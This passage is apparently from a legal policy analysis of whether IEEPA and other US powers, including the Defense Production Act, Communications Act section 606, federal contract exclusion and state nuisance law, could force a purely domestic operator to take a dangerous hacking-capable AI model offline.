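| Taking without compensation | Weak, except for testing | Weak, except for testing | Never; it can only win money later |

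## Why the order fails against a purely domestic operator

Of the three operators, Operator C could most easily challenge the order in court, because no foreigner has an interest in anything it uses, including its chips, which it bought outright. Yet its model can break into hospitals as easily as the other operators' models can.

### The draft order, clause by clause

| Clause | What happens when officials apply it to Operator C |
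|---|---|
| Finding | The president can make it only if foreigners are using the model, for instance through stolen accounts, and it prohibits nothing by itself |
| Designated model | It identifies the right model, but a definition prohibits nothing either |
| Compute | Operator C has no outside host, and no foreigner has an interest in its chips |
| Access | The ban requires a foreign interest in the weights, the compute or the contract for the service |
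| Transfers | Operator C may not send the weights to a foreigner, but it can keep running them |
| Listed dealings | American customers are paying an American company, so the ban doesn't apply |
| Shutdown | The command requires the same foreign interest as the ban on access |
| Property under investigation | At most, the Secretary can freeze the servers for 14 days |
| Full freeze in reserve | It covers only foreign persons |
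| Licenses | Operator C doesn't need permission for anything |

The temporary block needs a correction. It is the only prohibition in the draft without a condition about foreigners, so as written, it would let the Secretary freeze Operator C's servers just because they hold the weights. But section 1702 limits blocking during an investigation in the same way as every other power it lists. The Secretary could probably freeze the servers while checking real evidence of a hidden foreign owner, such as unexplained payments to an overseas account. A freeze imposed in the hope of finding a foreign owner would probably fail in court. The clause should therefore begin with wording such as "If the Secretary has specific evidence that a foreign country or national has an interest in the property, …"

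If the drafters instead deleted the foreign-interest wording from every clause, the order would look like a complete ban, but the president would be claiming a power that Congress didn't grant, because the limit comes from the statute. Better evidence of the danger wouldn't help, since a judge could accept every test result and still suspend the order against Operator C within days.

### How the Treasury reached an Illinois charity

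The government has used IEEPA to close down an American corporation. On December 14, 2001, the Treasury froze all the assets of Global Relief Foundation, an Illinois charity that worked in about 25 places abroad, including Afghanistan and Chechnya, while it investigated whether the charity supported terrorism. The charity argued that an American corporation owns its own property, so no foreigner could have an interest in its bank accounts.

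The federal appeals court in Chicago disagreed. In *Global Relief Foundation v. O'Neill* (2002), Judge Easterbrook distinguished a legal interest, held by the property's formal owner, from a beneficial interest, held by whoever the property is meant to benefit. He imagined Osama bin Laden putting his money into an Illinois trust managed by an American bank. The bank would be the legal owner, but the money would buy weapons for al Qaeda. Easterbrook therefore looked at how the assets "could be controlled and used". Global Relief spent its money abroad to benefit foreigners, which was enough to bring it under section 1702.

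The same reasoning protects Operator C, whose servers serve American users and earn money for Americans. Easterbrook explained the Supreme Court's *Dames & Moore* decision similarly, writing that American companies' claims against Iran were not Iranian property and were meant to produce money for use in the United States.

Two of the charity's three directors were foreign nationals, but Easterbrook did not rely on that. He wrote that neither foreign directors nor foreign stockholders change an American corporation's citizenship. He also held that a foreign beneficial interest does not automatically justify a freeze. Judge Richard Cudahy agreed with the result but warned that a foreigner's "interest" could be tenuous in some cases. The decision binds federal courts only in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin. It came 15 months after September 11, when judges had good reason to read the statute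 broadly.

*Global Relief* would be very useful to the government if Operator C were only pretending to be domestic. If a foreign intelligence service secretly controlled the company through American owners, having those owners' names on the share register wouldn't protect the company.

### Looking for a foreign interest

Few real companies are as thoroughly American as Operator C, so a government lawyer would still search its records.

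A Toronto pension fund's 1 percent stake in the company would be a weak basis for applying the order to the company's servers. Section 1702 sets no minimum stake, but the fund would own part of the company, not the servers, and it couldn't control how the company used them. A foreign bank's lien would be a stronger basis, but only for the servers that the company had pledged for the loan.

Foreign employees are a weaker basis for the order. An engineer from India remains an Indian national while living in Ohio, and section 1702 applies wherever a foreign national lives. But a salary gives the engineer no right to the weights. Many technology companies pay their staff partly in shares, which would make the engineer a foreign shareholder whose connection to the servers is as weak as the Toronto fund's.

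Operator C has no foreign users in the example, but a real service open to everyone in the United States would almost certainly have some Canadian students among its customers. A student's subscription is a contract in which a foreign national has an interest, so the government could repeat its argument against Operator B, that the same chips serve foreigners and Americans at once. But Operator C could close the student's account the same day. A judge would also hesitate to let one $20 subscription support a nationwide shutdown, because the foreign limit would then exclude almost nothing.

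If foreign hackers are using stolen accounts, the government could cite Easterbrook's words about control and use to argue that the hackers have an interest in those accounts, since they control them. But someone who steals a car doesn't acquire an interest in it in any ordinary legal sense. Even if a court accepted the argument, it would support a ban only on the stolen accounts, which Operator C presumably wants to close anyway.

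A foreign supplier's continuing rights are the most promising basis for an order. Suppose every server in the data center runs management software that Operator C licenses from a German company. The German company still owns the copyright, so the president could plausibly prohibit Operator C from using the software. If the servers can't run without it, the model would stop, but only until Operator C installed a replacement. A judge might also ask how a ban on German software deals with a threat to American hospitals. A German manufacturer's warranty on the cooling system would be much less useful. An order could stop the manufacturer's American staff from making repairs, but the model would keep running until something broke.

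### Foreign-made chips

In a 2024 chapter, the Center for American Progress and Governing for Impact proposed a more general way to reach a domestic company. Factories in Asia make most of the advanced chips that AI models need for training and operation. The two groups suggested that this dependence might give a dangerous model a "substantial part" of its source outside the United States. IEEPA could then cover a model built by an American company and used only by Americans.

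The argument that foreign-made chips give the threat a foreign source is not very strong. The model couldn't run without the chips, but the danger comes from what the model can do and who might use it. A getaway car assembled in Mexico doesn't make a bank robbery in Ohio a foreign threat. If foreign hardware were enough, nearly every danger involving a computer would qualify as foreign.

Even if a court accepted the argument, the government would still have to show a foreign interest in Operator C's property. The chapter's notes quote this requirement from section 1702 but don't identify which foreigner would have the interest. A manufacturer normally keeps no rights in a chip after selling it. Its patents don't change this, because under American law a sale ends the patent owner's control over the item sold. The August 2026 order on grid equipment also treats foreign production and a foreign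 interest as separate requirements.

The argument is stronger for chips that Operator C leases from a foreign company or hasn't finished buying from one, because the foreign company still has an interest in them. An IEEPA order could therefore delay Operator C's next expansion, but the model would keep running on the chips Operator C already owns.

### A use that no president has tried

Casey and colleagues wrote in a January 2024 Congressional Research Service report that no president had used IEEPA for a policy "primarily domestic in effect", though some scholars thought such a use would "probably be permissible" because the world's economies are so interconnected. The Center for American Progress cited that passage to support its argument about chips. The September 2025 revision of the report kept the statement about past presidents but softened the scholars' view to say only that a president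 "might be able to" do this.

The scholars' argument goes back at least to 1983, when a *Harvard Law Review* note said that the exemption for purely domestic transactions seemed "a limitation without substance" because few large transactions lack a foreign interest. That describes Operator B well, but it doesn't help with a company whose records officials have already searched without finding a foreign interest.

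Several IEEPA orders since 2001 have covered people of any nationality, which let the Treasury act against an Illinois charity. But an order can have some American targets without being a domestic policy. The terrorism order used against the charity addressed a foreign threat, and the charity was sending money abroad.

The finding still appears to hold in December 2026. President Trump's emergency tariffs came closest to an exception, since American importers had to pay them. But they applied to foreign goods, and the Supreme Court struck them down in *Learning Resources*. Before that ruling, JURIST's *How a Cold War Sanctions Law Could Become a Tool* warned that a government victory would let any president use IEEPA against Americans by calling them a "foreign-influenced threat". The government lost, and even if it had won, the label would have addressed only IEEPA's requirement of a foreign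 threat.

The distinction between foreign and domestic policy has nevertheless become less clear. *Major Questions Doctrine, Foreign Affairs, and the New Economic Statecraft*, a *Harvard Law Review* note, argues that recent presidents have used foreign affairs and national security to justify restructuring the domestic economy. A future president might well do the same to an AI company, but nothing in the 2026 record suggests that a court would accept that justification without a foreign interest.

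### How operators could cut their foreign ties

An operator that wanted to stay out of IEEPA's reach could copy Operator C. It would refuse foreign investors, borrow only from American banks and pay its foreign engineers entirely in cash. It would buy its equipment outright and avoid software that a foreign supplier could withdraw. It would also have to check every customer's citizenship. A company like Anthropic, with customers around the world, would lose too much money for this to be attractive, but a smaller one might manage it.

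Operator B has more to give up. The times below are estimates.

| Foreign tie | How Operator B could end it | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Customers abroad | Close their accounts | Hours |
| Foreign customers in the United States | Check citizenship and close accounts | Weeks |
| Foreign lender | Refinance with an American bank | Weeks |
| Affiliate abroad | Sell or close it, though its copy of the weights may survive | Weeks to months |
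| Foreign shareholders | Buy them out, or move the American service to a new company with only American owners | Months |

Operator B could begin before hour 0, because officials ask it to withdraw the model before the president signs anything. The new company would have to be genuinely separate. If it sent its profits to Operator B's old foreign investors, the government could use *Global Relief* to argue that those investors still had a beneficial interest.

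Section 1702 favors an operator that has made a clean break, because a past foreign interest lets the president demand information but not prohibit dealings. The drafters can still make it harder to cut ties after hour 0, because paying off a foreign lender is itself a dealing in property in which the lender has an interest:

**Existing foreign interests.** "From the signing of this order, no person subject to United States jurisdiction may, without a license, repay, transfer or release a foreign interest in the weights, the compute or a contract for the service. This does not prohibit ending a foreign customer's access."

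This illustrative clause would keep the foreign lender's claim on Operator B's hosting contract in place, and that claim may be the government's best argument for stopping the American service. It would also annoy a foreign bank that only wants to be repaid. A judge might ask why the government was preserving a foreign interest it had just called part of an emergency. The clause is probably worth including against Operator B, but it does nothing against a company that has already cut its foreign ties.

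### What else could stop Operator C

Congress could cover Operator C with a new statute based on the danger itself, but it hasn't passed one. An export-control letter would only keep foreigners away from the technology. The Center for American Progress also mentions the president's own constitutional power to respond to immediate threats. That power is a poor basis for closing a private data center. In 1952, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman couldn't seize the country's steel mills on his own authority, even though a strike threatened steel production during the Korean War.

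The remaining powers don't depend on a foreign interest, and none of them was written for this problem.

| Power | What it could stop | How fast | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Possibly the model's use of its chips | Days to weeks | Congress wrote it to increase production |
| Section 606(c) of the Communications Act | Possibly the whole data center | Hours | A server may not be the kind of device it covers |
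| Exclusion from federal contracts | Use by agencies, and perhaps by their contractors | A day to several months | The public service continues |
| Federal Trade Commission lawsuit | Sales of the model | Days, if a judge agrees | The commission has little experience with such dangers |
| State lawsuit or emergency order | The model's operation in that state | Hours to days | It depends on the state's law and officials |

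#### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president influence American industry for national defense, which now includes protecting critical infrastructure such as the power grid. Title I contains two powers that might help. The president can make a company accept government contracts and put them ahead of other work, and can allocate materials, services and facilities.

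Operator C could turn down an order to run government work in its data center, because it sells access to a model and doesn't rent out servers, and the regulations let a company refuse an order for a service it doesn't provide. Without that exception, officials could use the first power to fill the data center with government work, such as searching hospital software for weaknesses with a safer model. The public service would have to stop if that work needed every chip.

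An allocation order would be more direct, since it could assign the chips to other uses until Operator C met safety conditions. The Institute for Law & AI calls a similar plan "unprecedentedly aggressive". No president has used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War. The act also allows control of civilian markets only for materials that are scarce and essential to national defense. Advanced chips might qualify, but a dangerous model would not.

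Mehra (2025) raises a broader objection in *Executive Orders on AI*, arguing that Congress wrote the act to secure supplies. Presidents have used it to expand mining, speed up the Trans-Alaska Pipeline and get ventilators made during the pandemic. Mehra was criticizing President Biden's use of the act to make AI developers report on their models. The Institute thinks the claim that the act covers production but not restriction is legally dubious. Mehra's point is much stronger against a shutdown, because a report can help the government plan production, while closing a service produces nothing. The act's penalties are also light, at most a $10,000 fine and a year in prison.

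The Defense Production Act may not last long enough to help. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) reports that Congress had already extended it from January 30 to September 30, 2026. In August, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) produced a draft of the next temporary funding law, which included another extension of the act and continued neighboring programs until December 11. President Trump signed the funding law on September 2, and GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* says its funding ends on December 11. The act therefore probably expires then too, unless Congress extends it again.

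The government was still spending money under the act in October, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026). A pending House bill, described in the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), would renew the act for five years. The bill (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would limit control of a material's civilian distribution to one year, with a possible 180-day extension. That would be long enough for a safety dispute, but the act would still be a law for managing supply rather than for shutting down a product.

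While the act remains in force, its most useful part may be the power to gather information. The president can demand records and inspect a company's premises or property when needed to administer the act. Officials could use this power to find out how many copies of the weights Operator C has and who has been misusing the model. IEEPA gives them much less access to a domestic company's records.

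#### Section 606(c) of the Communications Act

Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close radio stations in a national emergency. It also covers devices that can emit electromagnetic radiation at certain frequencies and are "suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles". The president doesn't need a foreign threat to use it and could sign a closing order within hours.

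The Institute for Law & AI thinks the definition could arguably cover most of the computers and data centers used for AI, but it considers the section's use for AI unlikely and found that no president had ever invoked it. A server does emit some radiation, but showing that it is suitable as a navigational aid beyond five miles is harder. Congress added the navigation wording in 1951 because it worried that enemy aircraft could follow American signals. An AI model can give driving directions, but that is a weak reason to call its server a navigational aid. After the tariff ruling, a judge would probably want clearer statutory language before letting the president close a data center.

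The next paragraph of the law, section 606(d), fits a data center somewhat better because it lets the president close facilities for "wire communication", and the model reaches its users through cables. But it applies only during a war or a threat of war involving the United States. It might help if a hostile government were preparing to use the model in an attack, but not if the danger came from criminals or a training mistake.

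#### Exclusion from federal contracts

The government can stop buying from Operator C. Agencies could remove the model from their own systems and make their suppliers do the same as a condition of their contracts. This condition could affect many businesses, since federal contractors employ about one in five American workers, according to the Center for American Progress. The Institute for Law & AI thinks it would be new and aggressive but would likely survive in court. However, three federal appeals courts blocked an earlier contract condition, the Biden administration's rule that contractors' employees be vaccinated against COVID-19.

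The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows that exclusion does little to restrict a service sold to the public. The Pentagon labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which Rozenshtein called "legally dubious", but the label never stopped Anthropic from selling to the public.

In June, with the label still in place, the company released Fable 5 to everyone. Officials who wanted the model offline had to use export controls. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said, in effect, that the June order proved the Pentagon had been right to remove the company "from our building", although that removal had not kept the model off the internet.

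Exclusion would affect Operator C even less if it sold nothing to the government. A company that hopes for federal business might still withdraw a model to stay eligible, but Operator C has already refused one request, so officials shouldn't count on that.

#### Consumer-protection and state law

The Federal Trade Commission can sue a company over an unfair practice, meaning one that is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. Patients can't avoid an attack on their hospital's computers, so the test fits the example fairly well. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the commission can act on likely future harm, even when criminals misusing a product would be the more direct cause. The commission can also ask a federal judge for an emergency order, but the judge would have to agree over a single weekend to treat a hacking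 model as a consumer-protection problem. The commission's usual work is fraud, privacy and data security, and some commentators have called its powers an "awkward tool" for national-security risks.

A state could move just as quickly. Its attorney general can ask a local judge to stop a public nuisance, meaning an activity that unreasonably endangers public health or safety. This requires neither a foreign threat nor the president's signature. Because Operator C runs its model from a single data center, an order from a judge in the state where the data center is located could take the model offline nationwide.

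The state would have to persuade the judge that an attack was likely, because nobody has used the model to hurt anyone yet. Federal officials could help by sharing their test results and sending the testers as witnesses. Operator C could raise the same free-speech claims as in a federal case, and a state judge might order only a filter even if federal officials wanted a complete shutdown.

Some governors could act without waiting for a judge. Texas law, for example, lets the governor use private property when necessary to cope with a disaster, in return for compensation. It is uncertain whether a dangerous AI model counts as a disaster before an attack, and other states' laws differ. Federal officials would do well to learn in advance which state Operator C's data center is in and what that state's governor can do.
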